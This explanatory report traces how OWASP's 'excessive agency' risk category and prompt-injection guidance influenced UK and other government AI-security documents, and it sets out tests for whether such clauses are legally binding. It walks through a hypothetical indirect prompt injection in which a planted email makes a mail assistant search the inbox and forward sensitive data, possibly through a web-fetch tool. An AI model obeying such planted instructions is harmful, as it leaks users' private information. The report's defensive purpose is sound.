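# How government AI guidance took up practitioners' limits on AI agents, 2024 to 2026

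## The risk categories that practitioners defined for AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more. A tool is a function or connection that lets the agent read from or act on another system, for instance to search a mailbox, query a database or place an order. Since 2023, security practitioners have warned that agents cause harm when they have more tools, permissions or freedom to act than their task needs. Cybersecurity agencies, standards bodies and legislators have since addressed the subject, and some official documents cite the practitioners' work.

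Much of that work comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit community that publishes free guidance on software security. It became known for a ranked list of the ten most serious risks in web applications. In 2023 it added a similar list for applications built on LLMs, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. OWASP is neither a regulator nor a standards body. Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents, points out that nothing OWASP publishes has legal force on its own, though auditors and corporate buyers treat the material as a baseline.

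### How an agent acts, and how planted text can steer it

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent out of one, a developer gives the model descriptions of the available tools and surrounds it with ordinary software. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the software runs that request with whatever credentials the developer has supplied, then feeds the result back to the model, which writes its next request. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes this loop of repeated calls, in which each call builds on the output of earlier ones. (OWASP's word for tools is "extensions"; vendors also call them plugins or skills.)

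A developer can therefore limit an agent through the instructions to the model, or through the surrounding software and the systems it connects to, which can refuse a request whatever the model writes. Practitioners put most of their trust in the software and connected systems because of prompt injection, in which text planted in what a model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text in directly. The attacker can also hide it in a web page, document or email that the agent will read later, which practitioners call indirect prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP defines prompt injection more broadly, to include input from legitimate users that changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend.

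Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, a software security vendor, that prompt injection persists because instructions and data reach the model through one channel, so defenses can lower the chance of a successful attack but not bring it to zero. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection, a comparable weakness in databases, by sending the command and the data separately, but models have no such separation. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's LLM list, told ReversingLabs that prompt injection had at first looked like SQL injection, something that enough care would mostly prevent, and that this turned out to be wrong. If developers cannot rule out that someone will fool the model, they can still limit what a fooled model can do.

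### Excessive functionality, excessive permissions, excessive autonomy

OWASP's 2025 entry defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from an LLM, whatever caused the model to malfunction. The cause can be an attacker's injection or a weak model's mistake on a badly written prompt. The vulnerability comes from giving a system too much functionality, permission or autonomy. Because the category concerns how far a failure can spread, the remedies hardly mention the model.

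Excessive functionality means that an agent can use functions its task does not require. In OWASP's example, a developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository and installs a third-party extension that can also modify and delete them. The risk also arises when a developer tries out an extension, replaces it with a better one and never disconnects the first. Open-ended tools can cause the same problem, as when a tool meant to run one shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system) does not block others. Developers should give the agent only the tools it needs, limit each tool to the functions the task requires, and replace open-ended tools with narrow ones. For example, an agent that has to save its output to a file should get a tool that only writes files, since a general shell tool would let it do almost anything.

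Excessive permissions differ from excessive functionality in that they concern what other systems allow a tool to do, rather than which functions the tool offers the agent. In one OWASP example, an extension meant to read data logs in to a database under an identity that can also update, insert and delete records. Those permissions are excessive even if the extension has no delete function. In another, an extension meant to fetch one user's files connects through a privileged account that can open everyone's. OWASP recommends giving the tool's identity the least access it needs and enforcing that limit in the downstream system. An agent that recommends purchases might need to read only one table of products, so the database itself should block it from reading other tables or writing to any. An agent acting for a particular user should act with only that user's rights.

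An application has excessive autonomy when it takes high-impact actions without first checking them independently. OWASP's example is an extension that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. The remedy is to require human approval, either in the tool or in the system it connects to. For instance, an application that writes and publishes social media posts should require human approval within the function that publishes them.

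For all three, OWASP also tells developers to have downstream systems, rather than the model, decide whether an action is allowed, and to check every request against security policy. It treats logging and rate limits (caps on how many actions an agent can take in a given time) as second best because they reduce the damage from excessive agency but do not prevent it.

These remedies depend on two judgments that OWASP leaves to the developer. "Minimum necessary" can't be applied until someone has written down what the task is, and "high-impact" has examples, such as deleting documents, but no threshold. Leaving these judgments open is reasonable in advice to engineers who know their own systems, but an auditor trying to show that a company had not followed the advice would have to define the task and set the threshold.

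### The mailbox example

OWASP describes a case in which all three kinds of excess occur together. A developer builds a personal assistant that summarizes incoming email. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the mail plugin the developer picks can also send them. An attacker sends the user a message containing instructions for the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. When the assistant reads the message, the model follows the instructions and calls the send function. The mail service accepts the request, and the data is sent before anyone has reviewed it.

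Any one of three changes would stop that message from going out unseen. The developer could remove the excessive functionality by using a plugin that can only read mail. The model could still write a request to send, but no function would carry it out. The developer could remove the excessive permission by having the plugin log in through OAuth, a standard way for users to grant a program limited access to their accounts, and request only read access. The plugin would still have a send function, but the mail service would reject the call. Requiring the user to review every draft and press "send" would remove the excessive autonomy but leave the function and the permission in place.

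OWASP joins the three remedies with "and/or", but they are not equally strong. The read-only login works even when the plugin is badly written, because the mail service blocks sending. Human approval works only if users read what they approve. But it is the only one of the three that helps when an assistant's job includes sending mail, since that assistant needs both the function and the permission to send.

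None of the three prevents the injection or stops the assistant from reading the whole inbox on the attacker's behalf. If the assistant could also fetch web pages, the attacker could have it request an address on the attacker's server that contains the stolen text, and a read-only mail login would not prevent this. OWASP's more general advice, to withhold a web-fetching tool from any system that does not need one, blocks this route. A developer has to assess all of an agent's tools together, because tools that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination.

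When OWASP first published this example in its 2023 entry, *LLM08: Excessive Agency*, the planted email made the assistant send spam from the user's account. In the 2025 version, the email makes the assistant steal information. OWASP suggests limiting the rate of outgoing mail as a fallback in both versions, but the limit is much weaker against theft. It reduces spam roughly in proportion, whereas a single message may be enough to send out the stolen information.

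### From eighth place to third

OWASP has published three editions of the LLM list, and excessive agency has a different number in each.

| Edition | Number | State of the entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | LLM08 | Names the three causes; asks for human approval of all actions |
| 2025 (dated 18 November 2024) | LLM06 | Keeps the three causes; asks for human approval of high-impact actions; adds compromised peer agents as a trigger |
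| 2026 (dated 3 August 2026) | LLM03 | Keeps the three causes; refers readers to OWASP's separate list for agents |

The change on human approval removed an inconsistency. The 2023 entry had described excessive autonomy as a failure to check high-impact actions, but it prescribed approval for every action, which would have left an agent with very little to do on its own. The 2025 edition also broadened the category. According to Respan, OWASP dropped a 2023 entry on insecure plugin design and divided its subject between excessive agency (what a tool may do) and supply chain (where the tool came from).

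The risk numbers change meaning between editions. LLM06 was disclosure of sensitive information in 2023 and excessive agency in 2025, and in 2026 it is unbounded consumption, the risk that an application runs up uncontrolled costs. When a policy document cites "LLM06", readers need the year to know which risk it means and which edition its drafters used.

The move to third place coincided with a new ranking method. Until 2026 OWASP had ranked the risks by practitioners' votes alone. In its September 2026 announcement, OWASP (2026) describes testing that expert judgment against thousands of real incidents but gives no counts or weights. Those figures come from trade accounts of the list itself. According to ReversingLabs, the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to sort them. Of these records, 6,639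 (86%) had enough detail to classify. The vote made up three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents one-quarter. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) has the same numbers, and Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems...*, gives the same weights and the same count of 6,639. All of these accounts go back to the same project, so their agreement does little to confirm the figures.

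According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders chose the uneven split because they did not think one noisy year of data should overturn the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. With a quarter of the weight, the incident data can move an entry by a tier where opinion and evidence are far apart, but it cannot change the list as a whole. Prompt injection, for example, came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if injection did less harm than practitioners fear, and nobody can tell which explanation is correct from the incident record alone.

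The vote and the incidents seem to have given similar results for excessive agency, so its third place depends much less on the choice of weights than prompt injection's first place does. Michael Bargury of the agent security company Zenity, in a statement that OWASP published with its announcement, called excessive agency the risk on which expert judgment and the record agree most clearly. It is doubtful that the agreement is the clearest of any entry, because Invicti makes the same claim but also describes sensitive information disclosure as the one entry where the two fully agree.

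*なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a September 2026 column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, interprets the climb as a danger people had already described surfacing in practice as agents spread, and says OWASP made no special additions to the entry. Jeremy London of Keeper Security gave ReversingLabs much the same explanation. He said most early LLM applications were chat windows or single-step tools, but by 2026 agents with memory, file access and permissions of their own had become normal. Incident counts also rise when more people use a technology, so without a figure for how many agents were running, the 2026 data cannot show that a typical agent had become more dangerous.

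### Separate lists for agents

While revising the LLM list, OWASP also began separate work on agents. It later described *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025) as the first in a series of reference documents built on threat models, which are structured accounts of who might attack a system and how. Two threats in that document overlap heavily with excessive agency. In tool misuse, an attacker manipulates an agent into abusing tools it legitimately holds. In privilege compromise, an attacker exploits poorly managed permissions, such as a role the agent inherited or one that nobody revoked, to get actions carried out that should have been off limits.

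In December 2025 OWASP followed this with a ranked list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It puts the hijacking of an agent's goal first, tool misuse second, and the abuse of identity and privilege third. With the 2026 edition of the LLM list, OWASP distinguished the two rankings. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers the model as a component inside an application, and the agent list covers the model as an actor that can invoke tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. The mail assistant falls under both lists, and Respan reports that many real incidents do too. OWASP advises reading both.

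Anyone tracing influence will therefore find the same idea under several names. Drafters who write about "tool misuse" may have read OWASP even if they never use the term "excessive agency". An appendix to OWASP's 2026 LLM list also maps its ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including two from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OWASP drew those connections itself, so they are not evidence that NIST borrowed anything. The mapping also does not make the list a set of obligations. CyberSaint states explicitly in *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* that neither ranking is a compliance framework.

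### Least privilege, the older rule underneath

Much of OWASP's advice on agents applies the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, included it among eight design principles for secure systems. Their main argument for it was that it limits the damage from an accident or error, and OWASP now makes a similar argument about a model that someone has manipulated.

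OWASP's guidance draws on older security ideas besides least privilege. It tells developers to check every request that an agent makes to another system and calls this "complete mediation", the name of another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended separation of privilege, on the ground that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one. Requiring human approval of an agent's action is a similar safeguard. The extension that opens everyone's files through a privileged account is an example of the confused deputy, a problem that Norm Hardy named in 1988, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who has none. OWASP lists an article on the confused deputy among the references for its 2025 entry.

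The rule of least privilege is harder to apply to agents, because granting the smallest set of privileges for a job requires knowing beforehand what the job involves. That is fairly easy for a program that prints payslips and harder for an agent that works out its own steps. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, argued in an interview with ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behavior in advance, because the agent generates it afresh on every run. He expects more gates and approval steps to make systems both less capable and less secure, because an agent needs some freedom to find and repair its own faults. He would put the effort into detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt.

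The objection is strongest against excessive autonomy as a category, because the remedy requires someone to judge actions one at a time. It is weaker against limits on permissions. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login and authorization software, observed in the same article that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is not. A read-only login to a mailbox works even if no one can predict what the agent will try. Wilson's own recommendations, which Constantin summarizes, also tend toward such limits. They include read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a checkpoint that enforces policy between the model and everything downstream, and human approval reserved for actions that are hard to reverse. Most people who comment on these lists sell something related to them, and Constantin notes that Wilson is also chief AI officer of Exabeam,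 a security company.

The category of excessive permissions is close to a restatement of least privilege, an old security rule, for a new kind of program. This makes OWASP's influence hard to establish, because a government that tells companies to give their AI agents the least access necessary may have taken the advice from OWASP or from any security textbook of the past several decades. The phrase "excessive agency" and the division into functionality, permissions and autonomy are far more distinctive, so their use in government guidance would be stronger evidence of influence.

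## How to judge whether a document borrowed a category and whether it binds

Whether a document borrowed a category and whether it is legally binding need separate tests. A government agency can copy OWASP's categories into nonbinding guidance, and a legislature can set an enforceable limit on AI agents without consulting OWASP.

### Evidence of borrowing

A reader can test for borrowing by looking for a citation of the practitioners' work, then for distinctive wording, then for a matching structure, and finally checking that the practitioners' work came first. A document is graded "named source" if it cites that work for the category in question. It is graded "shared wording" if it has no such citation but uses terms its drafters are unlikely to have chosen independently, and "same idea only" if it gives similar advice in words that anyone in the field might use.

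A citation's weight depends partly on where it appears. ETSI (2026), one of Europe's three official standards bodies, separates three kinds of reference in its drafting rules. When a standard makes a normative reference to another document, that document's requirements become part of the standard. An informative reference points to useful material that nobody has to follow to conform. A bibliography lists further reading that the standard does not cite. An OWASP entry in a bibliography therefore suggests that the drafters knew the work, not that they adopted its categories, and the grade still depends on their wording. Other bodies are less strict about references, so a reader has to check what each citation supports. If a document cites OWASP for prompt injection and recommends least privilege without a source, only prompt injection is graded "named source".

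Shared wording is evidence of borrowing only if the drafters would have been unlikely to use it otherwise. "Excessive agency" is good evidence, but "least privilege" is not evidence by itself because the phrase is decades old. Counting keywords ignores this difference, misses any category that the drafters renamed, and produces false matches. For example, a search for "agency" in a paper by a cybersecurity agency will mostly find the publisher's name.

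A matching structure can reveal a renamed category. For example, OWASP divides excessive agency into three causes, which are surplus tools, surplus permissions and missing human approval. A document that gives the same three causes for a single weakness has the same structure, even if it gives the weakness another name. But someone listing what can go wrong with an agent might well come up with the same causes independently, so a matching structure alone leaves the grade at "same idea only". If some of the wording also matches, the structure can settle a doubtful case.

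Dates can rule out borrowing but can't prove it. OWASP published its ranked list for agents in December 2025, so an official text from mid-2025 cannot have borrowed from the published version. The official text's drafters might have seen an early version, or OWASP might have borrowed from them. Even when the dates fit, both documents may have drawn on an older source.

The procedure will miss drafters who borrowed without saying so. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, where they recorded a link between official AI documents only if one named another in its operative text. They found such links in 36 of 101 documents and treat that count as a minimum. Similarly, "same idea only" means that the text contains no good evidence of borrowing, though the drafters may still have consulted OWASP's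 list.

### Soft law

Scholars use "soft law" for rules that lack some features of ordinary law. In *The Concept of Legalization*, a study of international agreements, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) identified three such features. Obligation means that a rule legally binds someone. Precision means that it defines unambiguously what conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts, have authority to interpret and apply it. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) say law becomes soft when negotiators weaken one or more of these features, and they argue that states and firms often prefer soft law.

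Obligation, precision and delegation vary independently. Abbott and colleagues rate technical standards high on precision but low on obligation and delegation, and note that a declaration with no legal force can have exactly the same content as a treaty or a statute. A document about AI agents may therefore be detailed and sound strict without binding anyone.

Most international documents on AI are soft law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies only one as binding, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against treating NIST's risk framework, ISO standards, and OECD and UNESCO recommendations as interchangeable with binding rules.

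### Five questions about legal force

Obligation, precision and delegation are matters of degree, so it helps to turn them into tests with definite answers when deciding whether a clause binds a company that builds or runs an agent. A clause is a binding criterion for agents only if it meets five conditions: an identified party has to comply, the wording requires rather than recommends, the requirement is a testable condition on an agent's autonomy, permissions or tools, someone is responsible for checking compliance, and a breach has a legal consequence.

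This test is stricter than the scheme of Abbott and colleagues because it includes a question about consequences. They deliberately avoided defining law by enforcement because hardly any international institution would qualify. But companies operate under domestic law, which normally supplies courts and penalties, so it is worth knowing when a clause about agents is backed by neither.

**Who has to comply.** Guidance often addresses "organizations" without obliging any of them, and a voluntary standard applies only to those that choose to claim conformity. A binding text may oblige someone other than a company. The Council of Europe's convention, for example, places its duties on states, which then apply its principles through domestic law and can choose how to cover the private sector.

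In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility (Bisconti and Galisai, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, 2026). "Shall" marks what users have to do to claim that they follow the standard, but it does not make the standard law. ISO/IEC's *Verbal forms for the expression of provisions* (2011) told drafters to avoid "must" so that nobody would confuse a standard's requirements with statutory ones. Other official documents keep this distinction less strictly. Schwab and colleagues classed 94 of the 382 provisions they collected as "must" requirements, and most of the 94 were outside binding law. Binding texts can also use weak verbs. The treaty behind the International Monetary Fund, for example, obliges members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies.

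A condition is testable if two inspectors examining the same agent would reach the same answer. They probably would if the rule were "no payment above €500 without a person's approval", but probably not if it were "an appropriate level of autonomy". A vague clause can still bind, as plenty of effective law does. Abbott and colleagues contrast a speed limit with a ban on reckless driving, which works because courts decide afterwards what was reckless. American antitrust law developed in much the same way from a few broad phrases. But until a court or regulator has supplied a definite condition, a developer choosing an agent's tools has none to meet. A precise rule can also be lax. A €1 billion cap on an agent's payments would be easy to test but would restrict almost nobody.

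Whether a document binds depends partly on who checks compliance, which could be a regulator, a court or an independent auditor with legal powers. Voluntary measures often lack any mechanism for monitoring whether companies carry them out, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

Legal consequences of a breach include fines, orders to withdraw a product, loss of a license and liability for damages. Losing a certificate or getting bad publicity may hurt a company more than a small fine, but neither is a legal consequence.

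A clause must pass all five questions. Schwab and colleagues apply a similar rule to duties to report serious AI incidents. They argue that nobody can enforce such a duty in practice unless it specifies a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Of the 27 operative reporting provisions they found, only three stated both a deadline and a consequence.

A reader also has to check when a clause starts to apply, because a clause can satisfy all five questions and still not bind anyone yet. According to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, amendments made in 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's requirements for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products to 2 August 2028.

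### Limits, duties to assess and factors

Laws that mention autonomy or access to tools do so in three ways. A limit fixes what an agent may do, for instance by forbidding it to send a payment that no person has approved. A duty to assess requires a company to study the risk of letting the agent send payments, and perhaps to record what it decided to do about that risk. A factor is something a decision-maker must weigh. For example, a law might require a regulator to consider whether an agent can send payments when deciding if its developer needs a license.

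A duty to assess binds the company but sets no binding criterion for the agent. It is easy to mistake for a limit because it can be fully enforceable. An inspector can ask for the assessment and fine a company that has none. But the inspector can test only whether the company did the work, and the company itself decides how much the agent may do. Similarly, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) says the standards being written for the AI Act's accuracy requirement will probably support compliance with procedures and leave the key choices to the companies that provide the systems.

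Duties to assess can still be useful, because a company that writes down a limit for its agent gives regulators and claimants something to hold it to. This helps less if nobody outside sees the document. Of the provisions on systemic risk assessment that Schwab and colleagues found, fewer than a quarter require the company or agency to share the result with a named authority.

A factor restrains an agent even less, because it only requires the regulator to consider the agent's autonomy. The regulator could then license a highly autonomous agent or refuse a tightly restricted one and comply with the clause either way.

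### Three invented clauses

The following clauses are made up, but they resemble common types.

- A cybersecurity agency's guidance: "Organizations should give AI agents the minimum access they need."
- A voluntary technical standard: "The developer shall prevent the agent from sending any payment that a person has not approved."
- A statute: "In deciding whether a system requires a license, the regulator shall take into account its degree of autonomy."

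| Question | Guidance | Voluntary standard | Statute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to comply? | Nobody | Only developers who claim conformity | The regulator |
| Does the verb require it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can anyone test the agent against it? | No; "minimum" depends on the task | Yes; try an unapproved payment | No; it sets no degree of autonomy |
| Who checks? | Nobody | A certifier, if the developer hires one | A court, if someone challenges the decision |
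| What legal consequence follows a breach? | None | None | The court can overturn the decision |
| Binding criterion for agents? | No | No | No |

The guidance fails every question. The standard has by far the most useful wording for an engineer, but a developer can ignore it without breaking any law. The statute is the easiest of the three to misread, because it is law, contains "shall" and mentions autonomy. It fails only on testability, but that is enough, because a company reading it learns that autonomy matters to the regulator without learning how much autonomy its agent may have.

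Now suppose the legislature passes a second law that requires everyone who supplies agents to hospitals to meet the technical standard, gives an inspectorate power to test the agents, and sets a fine for failure. The sentence about payments now passes all five questions for those suppliers, even though its wording is the same.

### How voluntary texts gain legal effect

The hospital law is a case of incorporation by reference, which *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes as a law or regulation referring to one or more standards. The EU more often uses an indirect method. The European Commission asks a standards body to write a standard in support of a law and, if the result is satisfactory, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume it meets the corresponding legal requirements.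 Bisconti and Galisai stress that the legal effect comes from the citation, not from the standard itself. Even a good standard creates no presumption until it is cited. Certification under another standard is not a substitute. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI, does not amount to compliance with the AI Act.

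In theory, a company may ignore a cited standard and prove its compliance some other way. *Is it really all about the money?* (Kanevskaia, 2024) recounts how the EU's Court of Justice has grown skeptical of how voluntary such standards are. In 2016 the court held in *James Elliott* that they form part of EU law. In March 2024 it ruled that the public must have free access to four of them, and observed that cost and administrative difficulty would often make it hard for businesses to demonstrate compliance any other way. In a 2022 case, however, the court held that ISO standards referred to in EU legislation bind the public only if published in the Official Journal.

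A cited standard is therefore a borderline case for the five questions. It is probably best to score the statute's requirement as the rule and treat the standard as the usual way to prove compliance. A developer who departs from the standard does not break the law by doing so, but takes on the burden of proving compliance.

Recommendations can also carry some legal force. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) warn that although users can comply with a standard while ignoring its recommendations, a judge hearing a claim might decide that they should have followed them. A recommendation's force also depends on who publishes it. Schwab and colleagues counted 55 recommendations as enforceable soft law, because the body behind them has enforcement powers, and 126 as unenforceable. They cite AI guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates. The guidance is soft law in form, but a licensed institution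 that ignores it risks losing its license. A "no" on the five questions describes only the text, so a bank's lawyers would also need to consider the publisher's powers and how a judge might rule.

General laws are also easy to overlook, because they may never mention AI agents. Of the 20 binding instruments in the same study, 15 impose duties relevant to general-purpose AI without defining it, and the researchers had excluded laws with no specific connection to the subject. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches of personal data, names the authority that receives the reports, and provides for fines. If an attacker tricks OWASP's mail assistant into sending out customers' personal data, the company running it may have to report the breach under the GDPR, just as it would if an employee had sent the email. That duty is binding, but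 it does not address whether the assistant should have had a send function.

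## Cybersecurity guidance of 2023 to 2025 and the UK code that became a European standard

Six cybersecurity agencies published joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026. Before then, agencies mostly wrote about the security of AI systems in general, though some of that guidance also applies to agents. The earlier documents recommend access controls, and several mention least privilege, so a keyword search can make them look closer to OWASP's advice than they are.

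Access controls can limit which people and programs reach a model, to prevent theft and tampering. They can also limit what the model reaches on other systems, so that a manipulated model does less damage. OWASP's category of excessive permissions concerns only the second kind of limit.

### Protecting the model: the guidance of 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly released *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. CISA (2023) announced that 23 organizations had co-sealed the guidelines, which it described as recommendations. The named partners include the French cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). These two agencies later wrote a joint paper on LLM systems.

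The Guidelines are for providers of AI systems. NCSC expected providers who followed them to build systems that work as intended and do not reveal sensitive data to unauthorized parties. Least privilege in the Guidelines therefore limits users' access to a system's functions, which protects the system from people. A separate item covers protection from the system's own actions, without using the phrase "least privilege". If an AI component can trigger actions, such as changing files or sending output to another system, NCSC and CISA advise the provider to restrict the possible actions and, where necessary, add fail-safes outside the model. This is bounded tool access, although the Guidelines do not use that term. It is one item in a long list, and the provider decides which restrictions are appropriate.

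In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and six partner agencies, including CISA and NCSC, published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which expands on the parts of the Guidelines about deployment and operation. It is for organizations that use their own premises or a private cloud to run AI systems developed by someone else. It does not cover organizations that only use a system someone else has deployed.

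NSA and its partners treat the model mainly as an asset to guard. They are especially concerned about its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has copied the model. They recommend keeping the weights in isolated storage, limiting access to a small set of privileged users, and requiring two people to act together. They also recommend role-based controls so that only authorized personnel can reach the model. The phrase "least privilege" appears near the end, in a list of particularly important measures, and refers to access controls for the AI system. The measure does not limit an agent's permissions, though a keyword search would count it as a match with OWASP.

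Some other recommendations would help contain a manipulated model. The agencies advise organizations to design their architecture to manage risks "to and from the AI system", to run models in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), and to configure firewalls with allow lists, which block any connection not approved in advance. An allow list that covers outgoing connections would stop OWASP's mail assistant from sending stolen text to an attacker's web server. However, the agencies present sandboxes and firewalls as ordinary IT hardening and do not discuss which tools a model should have.

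They also mention a "human-in-the-loop" twice, once for rolling out new versions of an AI system and once for using AI to automate security work. Neither passage recommends that a person approve an agent's individual actions.

NSA and its partners cite OWASP only to support their advice on using a threat model. Their references include OWASP's governance checklist for LLMs and its top ten for machine learning. On limiting what an AI system can do, their guidance is graded "same idea only", and the idea is only faintly present.

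The agencies "advise" organizations to follow the recommendations and expect each reader to adapt them to its own circumstances, although many are worded as commands ("apply", "ensure", "require"). NSA (2024) aimed the document at owners of US national security systems and at defense companies, but the document itself does not oblige them to do anything.

### The permissions provision in the UK code

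The UK government went further on 31 January 2025, when its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. DSIT had based the draft on the 2023 Guidelines, as it explained in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, a consultation that ran from May to August 2024. The code has 13 principles, each divided into numbered provisions. Most provisions apply to "Developers", who create or adapt AI systems, and "System Operators", who deploy them.

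Provision 2.6 covers AI systems that interact with other systems or data sources, which includes agents, though it does not name them. Developers and System Operators "shall ensure" that the AI system's permissions on those other systems "are only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". This applies least privilege to the AI system itself and protects other systems from the model.

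The words "least privilege" appear in provision 6.3 of the Code, which requires Developers to create separate environments for developing and tuning models, with technical controls to enforce separation and least privilege. DSIT says this is to keep non-public training data inside those environments. Provision 2.6, which limits an agent, does not contain the phrase, so anyone who searches the Code for "least privilege" will miss it.

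OWASP's other two causes of excessive agency have weaker counterparts in the Code. Under 3.1.2, Developers "shall manage" the security risks of models with superfluous functionality. DSIT's example is a model that can process several kinds of input, such as text and images, in a system that needs only one. This provision concerns the model's own abilities, while OWASP's "excessive functionality" concerns the tools connected to the model. On autonomy, 4.1 says only that Developers and System Operators "should" build in the capability for human oversight. Provision 4.3 uses "shall", but it applies only where human oversight is already one of the system's risk controls. A developer could therefore follow every "shall" in the Code and still build an agent that acts without anyone's approval.

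Provision 2.6 is easiest to test when the system's purpose is written down. Provision 2.1 helps by requiring a documented assessment of the business need or problem before anyone decides to create the system. If that record describes an assistant that summarizes email, two inspectors would probably agree that permission to send mail breaches 2.6. But the company writes the record, so its description of the product determines how strict the limit is. If it lists sending mail as a feature, the permission is "required for functionality" and inspectors can check only the risk assessment that 2.6 also requires.

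DSIT lists "OWASP 2024" among the sources at the head of most principles. For Principle 2, it is one of 13 entries, alongside sources from technology companies, other agencies and the G7. The list does not connect OWASP to the provision on permissions. On its own, the Code is rated "same idea only" on all three causes.

### An implementation guide by one of OWASP's own leaders

The evidence of borrowing is much stronger in the guide that DSIT published with the Code. Respondents to the consultation had asked for help applying the provisions. According to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the web page for the two documents, the department commissioned John Sotiropoulos to write the guide. He was a security architect at the IT company Kainos and co-led the OWASP list for LLM applications. DSIT and NCSC officials reviewed each draft.

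For most provisions, Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes the threat, gives examples of measures and lists further reading. For provision 2.6, he describes the threat from "agentic systems", in which an AI system chooses its own actions and carries them out, typically through connections to other systems. Because those actions are not fully predictable and an attacker may coerce the system, he urges "extreme care" in setting up any account it will use. He calls the remedy "least-privilege access", the phrase that DSIT left out of the provision.

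One of his examples is a chatbot connected to a service such as a booking system. He tells its developers to give it narrow permissions at each connection and to consider what would happen if it used the connections in the wrong order or for unintended purposes. He then tells them to review the design for excessive agency "as defined in OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications". He also suggests listing every connection and permission and asking a security specialist what harm the chatbot could do with them. The further reading links to OWASP's 2025 entry, which was then about ten weeks old. Because the guide names OWASP, its grade for provision 2.6 is "named source", and there is no need to weigh similar wording.

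Sotiropoulos cites the same OWASP entry for 3.1.2, on superfluous functionality, but it matches less closely there. His examples include turning off a chatbot's unused speech features and removing image processing from a fraud detector. These measures reduce the model's attack surface, whereas OWASP recommends removing tools.

The guide's glossary also narrows the meaning of excessive agency to a situation in which an AI system can decide or act "beyond its intended scope". If a developer intends an agent to delete customer records without asking anyone, the glossary definition does not cover it, because the agent stays within its intended scope. OWASP would call this excessive autonomy. Readers who follow the guide's link to OWASP will find the broader definition.

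Sotiropoulos suggests matching human oversight to the stakes. When a chatbot schedules appointments or orders office supplies, he considers it enough that a person can cancel the action afterwards, because the impact is low to moderate. When it offers customers personalized packages, he says an operator should approve each one first, because the legal and reputational risks are high. OWASP made a similar distinction in its 2025 edition when it stopped asking for approval of every action. The guide does not cite OWASP on this point, so the grade for autonomy is "same idea only".

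OWASP's influence on the guide is unsurprising, since DSIT hired an OWASP project leader to write it. OWASP (2025) announced on the day of publication that its guidelines offered "a supporting foundation" for the government's. That describes the guide fairly but overstates OWASP's influence on the Code. DSIT traces the Code to the 2023 Guidelines. A citation in the guide shows how Sotiropoulos interpreted provision 2.6, but not where the provision's drafters got the idea.

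The guide adds no obligations. Sotiropoulos describes his measures as examples and says organizations can meet the provisions in other ways. He also left out any method for verifying conformity because, he says, standards bodies have their own process for writing one.

### From the UK code to EN 304 223

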